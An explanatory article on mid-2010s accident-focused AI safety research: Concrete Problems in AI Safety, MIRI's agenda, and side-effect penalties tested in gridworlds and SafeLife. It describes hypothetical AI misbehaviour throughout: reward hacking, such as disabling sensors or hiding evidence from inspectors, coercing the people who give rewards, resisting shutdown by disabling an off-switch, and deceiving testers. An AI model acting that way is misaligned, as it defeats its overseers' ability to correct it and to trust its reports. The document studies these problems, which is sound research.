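# The accident-focused AI safety agendas of the mid-2010s and what became of them

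## What were the accident-focused safety agendas?

The accident-focused safety agendas were research programmes from 2015 to 2017 that treated artificial intelligence (AI) safety as the prevention of accidents in machine-learning systems. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data, so engineers need not write it out rule by rule. The researchers wanted to use the methods of their day to study by experiment how such systems go wrong, without first assuming a machine far more intelligent than its makers. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) gave the best-known version of the idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which listed five research problems they judged ready for experiment.

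### Objectives, rewards and maximizers

An objective function is the formal measure that a machine-learning system is trained to increase. Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems*, gave examples in Conn's *Transcript* (2016), the record of a podcast interview with the risk researcher Seth Baum. The objective might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, the share of pictures an image classifier puts in the right class, or the probability that a program wins at the board game Go. In each case the number stands in for something the designer wants, and training has access only to the number.

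In reinforcement learning (RL), a system called an agent learns by trying actions in its environment, receiving a number called the reward, and shifting towards behaviour that brings more of it. The reward is the objective function. Unlike in ordinary classification, the agent's actions change the situation it meets next. In 2016, people were beginning to apply RL to machinery as well as video games. Amodei mentioned a recent announcement that Google was using it to control power in its data centres.

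A maximizer is an idealized agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value of one fixed objective. Write U(o) for the value that the objective gives to an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action a. The expected value of the action is then

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

with the sum running over all possible outcomes, and the maximizer takes whichever action makes EU(a) largest. Outside very small problems no real program can compute this sum, so the maximizer is a model to reason with and no description of a product. It does make plain what a mistake in U costs. If U counts only how quickly a box crosses the room, a maximizer will smash every vase in its path to save a second, because the vases appear nowhere in the sum.

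### From *Superintelligence* to the open letter

Much of the public argument about AI risk in the mid-2010s rested on that idealization. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much more capable than people could bring disaster on everyone by pursuing a goal its makers had specified badly.

Many machine-learning researchers dismissed this worry. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about such machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the summer of 2016 Conn watched four White House symposia on AI at which many speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then brought up control, transparency and bias as soon as they turned to their own research. Amodei thought that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and one of the most vocal sceptics, had doubts largely because the worry was so vague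 that it was unclear how anyone could work on it. Ng's complaint was instead that the danger was remote, and how remote a danger is doesn't determine whether researchers can find something to test. *Concrete Problems* tried to answer the complaint about vagueness and mostly left aside the question of distance.

An earlier attempt at common ground came in January 2015, with an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter called for research to make increasingly capable systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Almost anyone could agree with that aim. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported some 70 early signatories, including Bostrom, the three founders of the company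 DeepMind and the president of AAAI, a leading association of AI researchers. The number of signatories later passed 8,000. Elon Musk soon gave the institute $10 million for a research programme, as Galef (2015) announced in *January 2015 Newsletter*.

The letter came with an attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published under the same title. The document is broad. Its short-term half covers labour markets, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy before turning to the engineering of reliable systems, which it divides into four areas. Verification concerns whether the engineers built the system right, and validity concerns whether they built the right system. Security concerns manipulation by outsiders. Control concerns what people can still do once a badly built system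 is running.

The pages on validity come closest to the later work on accidents. Russell and colleagues consider proofs that if an agent's environment satisfies assumptions φ, then its behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. An agent with a flawless proof can still do harm, because φ may be false in the real world or ψ may fail to capture what people want. Their example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. A proof can't catch this kind of error because "desirable" has no formal definition to check ψ against.

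The long-term half of the article applies the same four headings to much more capable systems and returns to the maximizer. A system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not then complete the task, and to gather resources, because they help with most tasks. Russell and colleagues recommended research on systems without these tendencies. They also quoted, without disputing it, a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that had reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid and sustained self-improvement by machines.

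Russell and colleagues justified working on such things anyway by comparing the research to insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a non-negligible probability is likewise enough to justify a modest research budget. To warn against confident dismissal, they recalled that Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. This is a sound argument for spending some money, but it doesn't help a researcher decide what to spend it on. Most of the article's long-term items are theoretical questions, though it does suggest, in half a sentence, experiments on simple systems that show these tendencies.

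In June 2015 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, published a blog essay, "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems", which approached safety by contrasting ordinary and extraordinary engineering. A year later he and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems*. It remarks that a gap between what a designer intended and what the finished system does occurs in almost any engineering discipline, and cites Steinhardt's essay for the idea that this gap may matter particularly in AI. The paper also credits his essay and blog posts by Paul Christiano, another co-author, as inspiration for parts of it.

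### What counted as an accident

Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems* in June 2016. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from the poor design of real-world AI systems. The word "unintended" excludes deliberate misuse, which the paper lists with security, privacy and fairness as neighbouring subjects for other researchers. Under this definition, accidents result from design choices that engineers could make differently.

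A real example of what they had in mind came from the year before, when Google's photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Nobody at Google intended this, and nothing in the classifier marked the label as offensive. Amodei attributed the error to faults in both the classifier and its training data, which consisted largely of photographs of white people.

The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process things went wrong. Its running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office.

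The designer may have written down the wrong objective. Better learning is then no remedy, because the system would do harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. Two of the five problems belong here:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its objective gives the vase no weight.
- Reward hacking: the robot, which earns its reward for an environment free of messes, disables its own vision so that it finds none.

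In other cases, the designer may know the right objective, or at least have a way to check it, such as asking a person, but evaluating it often enough is impractical. The system then has to extrapolate from a few samples.

- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out stray candy wrappers and put aside stray phones, though it can only rarely ask people whether they have lost anything.

Lastly, the objective may be correct but the learning faulty, because the system relies on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple for its task.

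- Safe exploration: the robot, while trying out different ways to mop, puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: the robot learned its trade on a factory floor and uses the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Distributional shift is classed as a learning problem, even though it causes trouble only after training. The reasoning is that a system with accurate beliefs about offices would behave well in one, so the fault lies in its training.

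The scheme is useful because each source of accidents calls for a different fix. More data may help the robot work in the office, but it won't stop the robot from knocking over the vase. The categories do overlap, and Amodei and colleagues point out some of the overlaps themselves. When the true objective is too hard to evaluate often, a designer may train on an easier substitute, but that substitute is a somewhat wrong objective and makes side effects and reward hacking more likely. Having a person approve every risky experiment would make exploration safer, but the robot may need to run more experiments than anyone has time to check.

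### Accidents as an engineering problem

Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents was unnecessary for a productive discussion of accidents and tended to make it speculative and imprecise. They cited two critics of Bostrom's book, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, in support. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) similarly wrote that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and that it was time to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research.

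In practice this meant working on the systems of the day, chiefly RL agents and classifiers, and proposing experiments for each problem that somebody could run. To study side effects, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests a toy world in which an agent must move a block past vases without being told to avoid them. The obstacles change every time so that the agent cannot memorise a safe path. To study oversight, the experimenter shows the agent its reward in a random tenth of episodes and checks whether it learns nearly as fast as when it sees the reward in all of them. For reward hacking, the paper proposes a simulated world in which an agent can distort its own perceptions, and for exploration, a varied set of small environments with pitfalls that a clever agent could foresee. For distributional shift, it proposes building a speech recogniser that reliably estimates its own accuracy on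 unfamiliar accents and background noise. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* of 2017, a collection of small test environments, took up this style of work.

Amodei and colleagues argued that wrong objectives come from general causes, such as a cleaning robot being able to see only part of the office. A remedy for a general cause may carry over from one task to the next, since knocking over furniture is bad for a painting robot and a cleaning robot alike. This was their answer to the objection that none of this is research, because a designer whose robot breaks a vase wrote a bad objective and should write a better one. They granted that engineers could handle many safety problems of 2016 case by case, for example by programming a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. That works when the possible disasters are few and the designers know them all in advance, but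 an agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways for anyone to list.

The five problems were "concrete" in how they could be studied, but the harm was mostly still to come. Olah called them "minor issues today" and long-term research questions. Amodei and colleagues named three trends that they expected to make accidents worse. First, RL, which ties an agent closely to its surroundings, was becoming more promising. Second, agents and environments were growing more complex. A complex environment gives an agent more things to break, and an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They suggested that this might explain why side effects and reward hacking had received so little study. Third, systems were gaining autonomy. A program that only makes recommendations to a person has limited power to do damage, while one that controls an industrial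 process can cause harm that people are unable to correct in time.

The other half of the engineering attitude was what Amodei, in the interview with Baum, called the empirical feedback loop. A researcher who suspects a problem in a system runs a test, finds that only part of the problem is present, revises the idea and tests again. The paper contrasts this approach with that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had studied several of the same problems at what Amodei and colleagues called "a more philosophical level". MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda in 2016. The paper still calls for a principled approach that would stay relevant as systems grew more powerful, but Amodei and colleagues wanted theory to be tested against experiments, and there had so far been few on side effects and reward hacking.

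### How the paper was received

In an interview with Baum published at the end of August 2016, ten weeks after the paper came out, Amodei said the reception had been "extremely positive", more so than he had expected. The press had picked up the story from Google's research blog, and most articles described serious engineers working on practical problems, without bringing up killer robots. AI researchers liked the paper too. Etzioni had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei attributed the reception to how concretely the paper posed the problems, which made it possible for someone to write another paper about them.

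This is an author's account of his own paper, given to a friendly interviewer on the podcast of the organisation behind the 2015 letter, which is a reason to treat it with some caution. Etzioni also hardly needed persuading that autonomous software should be safe. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had published a call for AI researchers to find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm humans. His doubts concerned long-term risk, and he could praise *Concrete Problems* without giving up any of them, so his approval was less of a change of mind than it looks.

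Baum suspected that indifference would be a bigger obstacle than opposition. When he raised social questions as an engineer, his colleagues listened and then went back to work. Amodei had met the same attitude and did not much mind it, even in a large part of the field, as long as enough other people worked on the problems. He thought too few had been doing so a year earlier.

Amodei said that people who worried about superintelligence were also pleased with the paper, although it had set their scenarios aside. He called his difference with them "tactical". He accepted that the extreme scenarios might eventually arise, and thought they would come from side effects or reward hacking in a system more powerful than any human.

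## Did the accident agendas do without the idea of a maximizer?

The accident agendas only partly did without the idea of a maximizer. *Concrete Problems* left out superintelligence, but two of its five problems, negative side effects and reward hacking, are about what happens when an agent is good at maximizing a bad objective. Safe exploration and distributional shift are about agents that do harm because they don't know enough, which can happen without anything like a maximizer. Scalable oversight can involve either kind of failure.

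The formula for expected value separates two kinds of error: errors in the value of an outcome, U, and errors in its probability, P. A more capable agent tends to do more harm if the designer got U wrong, but more learning usually helps if U is right and the agent has P wrong.

### Good at the wrong thing

Amodei and colleagues write that an agent whose objective covers only one part of its environment may badly disrupt the rest for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. Only an agent close to a maximizer behaves like this. An agent satisfied with crossing a room in a decent time might or might not go around a vase in its path. In the podcast interview that Conn hosted, Baum said the problem sounded like the genie who grants exactly what you wished for, whether or not you like the result. Amodei accepted the comparison for the systems of the time, though he hoped people would someday build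 systems with more common sense.

The idea also came from people who worried about maximizers. Amodei and colleagues credit an earlier, informal version of the side-effects problem to Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong (2012), in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, began with "Clippy", a superintelligent machine whose only goal is paperclips and which would fill the universe with them. He argued that reduced impact is impossible for such a machine. For example, it doesn't matter who the next American president is if an AI aims to cover the universe in little smiley faces.

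Armstrong briefly considered building a satisficer, an agent that stops once its result is good enough, but thought it unlikely to work. He kept the maximizer and looked for a penalty on impact to add to its objective. A commenter objected that an AI with a huge penalty to minimize would use enormous power to minimize it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) were still concerned with powerful machines. They wanted an AI that would not change the world extensively even if its makers gave it a simple or dangerous goal.

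Reward hacking has a similar origin. Amodei and colleagues call it a generalization of "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of whatever computes its reward and gives itself a high reward. Their proposed experiment with distorted perceptions builds on the "delusion box" that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011.

Some of the warnings about reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are fairly extreme, although the paper sets extreme scenarios aside. If a person decides the reward, the agent has an incentive "to coerce or harm them" to get it. Designers might plant a weakness as a trip wire to catch an agent that tries to cheat, but Amodei and colleagues concede that a sufficiently capable agent could recognise the trap and do harm elsewhere.

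Still, reward hacking doesn't require an agent that calculates expected values. One of the paper's examples is a circuit that engineers evolved with a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps varying the designs that score best. The engineers wanted a circuit that kept time, but they got a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer. The circuit did no planning, and the search process that did the maximizing was weak. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, a talk its executive director gave at Google, describes the genetic algorithm as mere hill climbing in a very small space of solutions.

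Advertising software can go wrong with even less search. If it shows popular ads in larger type, those ads get more clicks, so the software enlarges them further, until clicks no longer measure which ads are useful. Like Clippy, these cases involve optimization pressure on a flawed measure. A full maximizer is the limiting case, searching so thoroughly that it finds any flaw in the measure.

### Errors of ignorance

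Safe exploration concerns an agent that does not always maximize. Many RL programs explore by occasionally picking a random action, which is usually not the one with the highest expected value. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. A maximizer with the right objective and a little knowledge of tigers would buy the book, so the harm here comes from failing to maximize. In the interview, Amodei compared an exploring agent to a child who has never touched a stove and doesn't know what the button does.

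Amodei and colleagues point out, however, that planning can make exploration more harmful. A program that explores by following a coherent but bad plan over a long period could do more harm than one that acts at random.

Distributional shift can also cause accidents when the agent's objective is correct. The paper gives the example of an agent that overloads a power grid because it confidently but wrongly perceives a shortage in one region. This agent could be a maximizer, since the definition doesn't require its beliefs to be accurate. But a much sloppier agent with the same false belief would overload the grid too, so maximizing doesn't explain the accident.

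MIRI argued that wrong goals can cause worse accidents than false beliefs. A system with false beliefs about the world scores badly by its own objective, so it has an incentive to correct them, and they limit what it can accomplish until it does. A system with the wrong goal has no such incentive to correct it, and the error need not make the system any less capable of pursuing that goal. The argument is persuasive for harms that require a long plan, because an agent with false beliefs will fail at many of the steps, but much less so for the power grid, where one wrong action is enough to cause serious harm.

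Scalable oversight is a problem with or without a maximizer, because a substitute for human judgement that is easier to obtain can fail in two ways. Amodei's example of a hard judgement was a concert ticket lying on the floor, which the robot can throw away if the concert was yesterday but which is valuable if the concert is tomorrow. A robot that has asked too few questions may get this wrong out of ignorance. Another robot, whose reward depends on whether the user looks happy with the office, may have enough information about the mess and still sweep it under the rug, because it has learned that hiding the mess earns more reward.

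### The box and the vase in numbers

The paper's simplest example, a robot that must move a box past a vase, shows why the two kinds of agent need different remedies. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The straight path takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, for a score of 10 − 4 = 6. The detour takes 6 steps and leaves the vase intact, for a score of 10 − 6 = 4.

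A robot that maximizes this score breaks the vase every time. Better cameras don't help, because the robot may already see the vase perfectly well. More practice doesn't help either, because a clumsy beginner sometimes misses the vase by luck, and training removes those lucky misses. The robot would break the vase even if the detour lowered its score by only a hundredth of a point.

The designer can fix this by subtracting a penalty c for a broken vase. The straight path then scores 6 − c, and the robot prefers the detour only if

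6 − c < 4, that is, c > 2.

A penalty of 1 doesn't change what the robot does. The designer has to think of vases in the first place and know roughly what the vase is worth compared with the robot's time. A real office contains many other breakable things, so researchers looked for a general penalty on impact.

A learner whose objective already includes a penalty of 5 for breaking the vase goes round when it detects the vase, because the straight path scores 1 and the detour scores 4. One time in twenty it fails to detect the vase, scores the straight path at 6, and takes it. It therefore breaks the vase in 5% of the runs that have one in the way. Better perception is the obvious remedy, and lowering the error rate to one in a hundred lowers the breakages to 1%. Raising the penalty to 50 has no effect, because the learner assigns zero probability to a vase being in the path when it fails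 to detect one.

A larger penalty would help if the learner accounted for failures in its perception. If it assigns a 5% chance to an unseen vase whenever the path looks clear, the straight path is worth 6 − 0.05c, where c is the penalty. That is less than the detour's value of 4 once c is above 40. With a penalty of 50, the learner always takes the detour, which adds two steps even when there is no vase. This cautious learner is still a maximizer, but its maximizing does no harm because it has the right objective and a realistic estimate of how often it misses a vase.

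Human oversight also affects the two agents differently. Suppose the original maximizer loses 5 points for a broken vase, but only when somebody inspects the room, which happens in a fraction f of runs. The straight path is now worth 6 − 5f on average and the detour is worth 4, so the robot takes the detour only if f is above 0.4. If it can hide the pieces by taking one more step, it scores 5 on the straight path and will break the vase even when every run is inspected.

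The robot that values the vase gains nothing by hiding the pieces. It can use an inspector's report to learn what it failed to see, and even occasional reports could improve its perception.

### MIRI's version of the problems

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight research topics for MIRI the same year. They acknowledged a fair amount of overlap with *Concrete Problems*, and the two groups had been talking. Taylor and colleagues thank Paul Christiano, and to a lesser extent Amodei and Olah, for seeding many of the initial ideas, and Jessica Taylor is thanked in *Concrete Problems*.

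| MIRI's topic | What the research should achieve | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | The system notices when its training data leave a case undecided, and asks | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | The system imitates people at complex tasks | No direct counterpart |
| Informed oversight | The system acts in ways that an overseer can assess accurately | Scalable oversight |
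| Generalizable environmental goals | The system pursues a state of the world, whatever its sensors show | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | The system avoids bizarre edge cases of what people asked for | No direct counterpart |
| Impact measures | The system reaches its goal with few side effects | Negative side effects |
| Mild optimization | The system does well enough and then stops trying | No direct counterpart |
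| Averting instrumental incentives | The system has no default reason to deceive its operators or compete for resources | No direct counterpart |

Safe exploration is not one of the eight. Perhaps people thinking about much more capable machines would naturally leave it out, since it is the problem that depends most on a learner's inexperience.

The main difference is what counts as a solution. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than those of 2016. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the system not discovering some fact or not thinking of some strategy. Their example was a machine asked to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. It could acceptably rent computers to search through remedies, but not fill the world with robotic laboratories that damage the biosphere, even if that made the experiments go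 faster.

Some of the proposals in *Concrete Problems* seem to fail this test. One is to train an agent so that it can't understand how its reward is generated, which makes the reward harder to hack. That was reasonable to try on an RL agent of 2016, but it relies on the kind of ignorance that Taylor and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on. They also had in mind guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after some period. The robot that breaks 1% of vases would not meet that standard, though Amodei's group would count it as a success.

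Oddly, MIRI's researchers were the ones who made *not* maximizing an explicit goal. Amodei and colleagues suggested capping an agent's reward, but MIRI explained why a cap may not be enough, using the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron in the film *Fantasia*. In MIRI's example, the broom gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, so its reward is capped and extra water earns no extra points. But its expected score equals the probability that the cauldron is full, and a maximizer can nearly always raise that probability a little, so even a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will fetch more water in case of a leak.

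Mild optimization was meant to deal with this. Taylor and colleagues discuss Bostrom's suggestion of an agent that accepts any plan above a threshold, and a flaw that Bostrom had admitted. If the task is to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence, the first acceptable plan the agent finds may be to make as many as physically possible. In the example of the box and the vase, an agent that accepts any score of 4 or more would accept both paths. If it chose by tossing a coin, it would break the vase half the time, which is an improvement but still not safe.

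Taylor's own proposal was the "quantilizer", which ranks a pool of possible actions and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. For the choice to be both safe and useful, the designer needs a pool in which an ordinary action does little harm but one of the top 1% still gets the job done. Taylor and colleagues admitted that such a pool is difficult to define.

They also remarked that many systems of the day were already mild optimizers because they lacked the resources to optimize harder. They expected this protection to weaken as AI improved. *Concrete Problems* has no comparable discussion of how hard an agent should optimize. It takes the optimizing agent of ordinary RL as given and looks for better objectives, supervision and learning.

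### How tactical was the difference?

Amodei told Baum that he found the work of Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, "quite thought provoking". He called his difference with them "tactical" and traced Bostrom's scenarios to the five problems in his own paper, especially side effects and reward hacking.

This is consistent with the paper's argument against invoking extreme scenarios, although the emphasis is very different. That argument is advice about how to do research, and it leaves open whether the scenarios could happen. Amodei and colleagues also said their work was likely to help with both short-term and long-term risks, though they found the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge".

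The claim is harder to accept when extended to all five problems. Side effects and reward hacking plausibly get worse as an agent gets better at finding high scores. But a much more powerful learner should know more, so it might make fewer mistakes like putting a wet mop into a socket, though each mistake might do more damage.

MIRI also gave reasons to doubt that the difference was only tactical. Rockets and aeroplanes rely on the same physics, but rockets explode far more often than aeroplanes crash because rockets operate under much greater stress. Likewise, a very capable system might fail in ways that weaker ones never show, for example by deceiving the people who test it. Its makers might also be unable to repair it if the fault lies in the part that accepts repairs, as with a space probe after launch. Amodei's empirical feedback loop depends on failures that show up in tests and that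 researchers can survive. If the worst failures appear only in the most powerful systems, researchers may learn the wrong lessons from practising on cleaning robots.

Neither side had much evidence about such systems in 2016. Amodei's position was easier to test, and he said only that he hoped work on current problems would "start to shed light" on the later ones. MIRI's argument is a reason not to rely on that hope alone, but it doesn't show that the experiments were useless.

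The accident agendas were therefore precursors mainly in their method, which showed how to study unsafe behaviour without first settling whether advanced AI will be a maximizer. They still relied on the idea of a maximizer for the two problems that need it. The work on safe exploration and distributional shift dealt instead with machines that do harm by mistake, and so partly anticipated the later "hot mess" argument that capable AI may fail more through erratic behaviour than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But in 2016 Amodei and his colleagues presented such mistakes as faults that better learning could reduce. They did not predict that such mistakes would dominate in more capable systems, and Amodei's remarks about Bostrom suggest that he expected something closer to the genie.

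## Did research on negative side effects produce a working method?

Researchers developed penalties for negative side effects that work in small simulated worlds and, less reliably, in a large one. They did not find a penalty that designers could add to any objective and trust to protect whatever they had forgotten to mention.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) defines negative side effects as harm that would still occur if an oracle gave the agent the best possible policy for its reward. This includes a robot breaking a vase to save two steps, but not a robot breaking a vase because it failed to see it.

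To penalize negative side effects in general, researchers needed to measure how much an agent disturbs its surroundings and subtract that from its reward. Amodei and colleagues thought even a crude measure might help, because the world is already arranged fairly well by human standards, so a random change is more likely to make it worse than better.

The measure also has to permit changes that the task requires. An agent can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues noted in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They wrote the agent's total reward as

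r − β × d,

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state of the world and some baseline state, and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs, because the omelette earns a lot, and walks around the vase, because breaking it saves only a little time. The designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure distance from it, and both choices turned out to be difficult.

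### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the world's starting state. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that with this baseline the agent would resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated the problem in a gridworld, a simulated world of squares through which an agent moves one step at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, and the agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the sushi. Under some penalties with this baseline, the agent takes the sushi off the belt so that nobody can eat it, which the researchers called interference.

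Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline fails in a different gridworld, where a belt carries a vase towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalised for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on. Cancelling the good effect of its own task in this way is called offsetting.

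In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent is then penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna's group adopted this "stepwise" baseline in a revised version of their paper.

The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a high building, the vase will break whatever the agent does next, so by the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline. To catch this, both groups simulated two cases, one where the agent lets go and then does nothing and one where it never lets go, and compared the results. This requires a model to predict the consequences, which was easy to supply in a gridworld.

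All of these repairs assume that doing nothing is harmless. Amodei and colleagues gave the counterexample of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues described a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. An agent driving the car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. The designer could use "follow the road" as the baseline instead, but would then need a different baseline for each task, which a general penalty was meant to avoid.

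### Measuring the distance

The result of directly comparing two states depends on how the designer describes them. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a spinning fan, which changes constantly if the description includes the position of its blades, but not at all if the description includes only that the fan is on.

Researchers on safe exploration had often asked instead how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. A penalty based on that difficulty avoids comparing descriptions of states directly, but it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. After breaking one vase, the agent incurs no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

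Relative reachability, which Krakovna's group introduced in 2018, looks at every state the agent could have reached:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Here |S| is the number of possible states, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent has put out of reach, compared with the baseline. States that have become easier to reach don't change the penalty.

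In the example of the box and the vase from the previous section, the straight path breaks the vase and scores 6, while the detour scores 4. If every state is either "vase intact" or "vase broken", in equal numbers, then breaking the vase puts half of all states out of reach. If the robot pays the penalty once, the straight path scores 6 − 0.5β, and the detour wins only if

6 − 0.5β < 4, that is, β > 4.

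The designer never has to mention vases, which is an advance on the hand-written penalty, but the penalty still depends on how the room is described. Suppose the description distinguishes nine ways for the vase to lie in pieces, so that there are ten versions of the room. All ten are possible while the vase is intact and only one is possible afterwards, so d is 0.9 and the weight only has to exceed about 2.2, even though the vase is worth the same to its owner under either description.

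Averaging also gives odd results when damage is repeated. In a room with many vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, breaking the second adds a quarter, and breaking the tenth adds less than a thousandth. Breaking a hundred vases is penalized more than breaking one, as the researchers intended, but less than twice as much. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That might help, but it brings back some of the work that the penalty was supposed to save.

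### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner's group started from what happens after a mistake. A designer who sees a robot misbehave can correct its reward, but the correction is no use if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs. They therefore wanted the agent to preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, which nobody had yet managed to write down. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of other goals as stand-ins. In its later, averaged form, the agent's reward is

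R(s, a) − λ × average of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)|.

Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could still collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as it could. The weight λ plays the same role as β.

Suppose the box-moving robot has three auxiliary goals. One is to put flowers in the vase, which is worth 10 points if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. Neither path affects the other two goals. Breaking the vase changes the average by 10/3, so the detour scores higher if λ is above 0.6. If none of the three goals involved the vase, the robot would receive no penalty for breaking it.

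Turner and colleagues found that a list of only five randomly generated goals was enough to stop an agent in a gridworld from pushing a crate into a corner. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. Spilled paint on a factory floor, for example, makes almost any task there harder.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because Turner's group wanted to discourage a robot from disabling its off switch. A robot can achieve nothing once it is off, so if it is about to be switched off, disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this, but a penalty on any change does. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out, however, that such a penalty can also discourage the agent from making changes that people would welcome.

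### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna's group tested combinations of baselines and distance measures in three gridworlds, averaging each result over 20 runs. They scaled the scores so that 0 meant the unsafe behaviour and 1 the desired one. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98 in the vase world and 0.8 in the sushi world. In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility lowered the score to 0 when the baseline was the starting state, so a badly designed penalty was worse than none. The agent needed a penalty to behave well only in the third world, where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner permanently. It scored 0 there without a penalty and nearly 1 with either relative reachability or attainable utility.

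Two of the three worlds mainly tested whether the penalty itself caused unwanted behaviour. The researchers acknowledged this and called avoiding such behaviour "a bare minimum".

Turner's group used five gridworlds, adding tests with an off-switch and with a person the agent might bump into. The full version of AUP got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learner in two. These results are weak evidence that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability, because Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five too if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains. The full version of AUP also had a perfect model of its world, which let it look nine steps ahead, and a version without the model disabled the off-switch.

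The penalty's weight, λ, also mattered a great deal. In these gridworlds, an episode ended when the agent reached its goal, and the agent could achieve nothing else after that. Finishing the task therefore incurred the largest possible penalty, and with λ above 1 the agent never finished.

### SafeLife

A gridworld with a single vase gives an agent few chances to do damage that its designers didn't expect. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offered a harder test. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to simple rules about its neighbours. The agent walks around the grid, creating or destroying living cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or for removing red cells, but its reward doesn't depend on the green patterns in between. Many of these are fragile, and a disturbance can spread in ways that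 are hard to predict. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on memorising one layout.

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of an episode with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. Wainwright and Eckersley insisted that nobody should train an agent on this score, because the agent would learn only to spare green cells, not to avoid side effects in general.

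The researchers first trained agents with no penalty, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training as the agents became less clumsy. After that, the agents got better at their tasks but no safer. One would expect this if the remaining harm came mostly from the objective, as with the robot that sees the vase but has no reason to avoid it.

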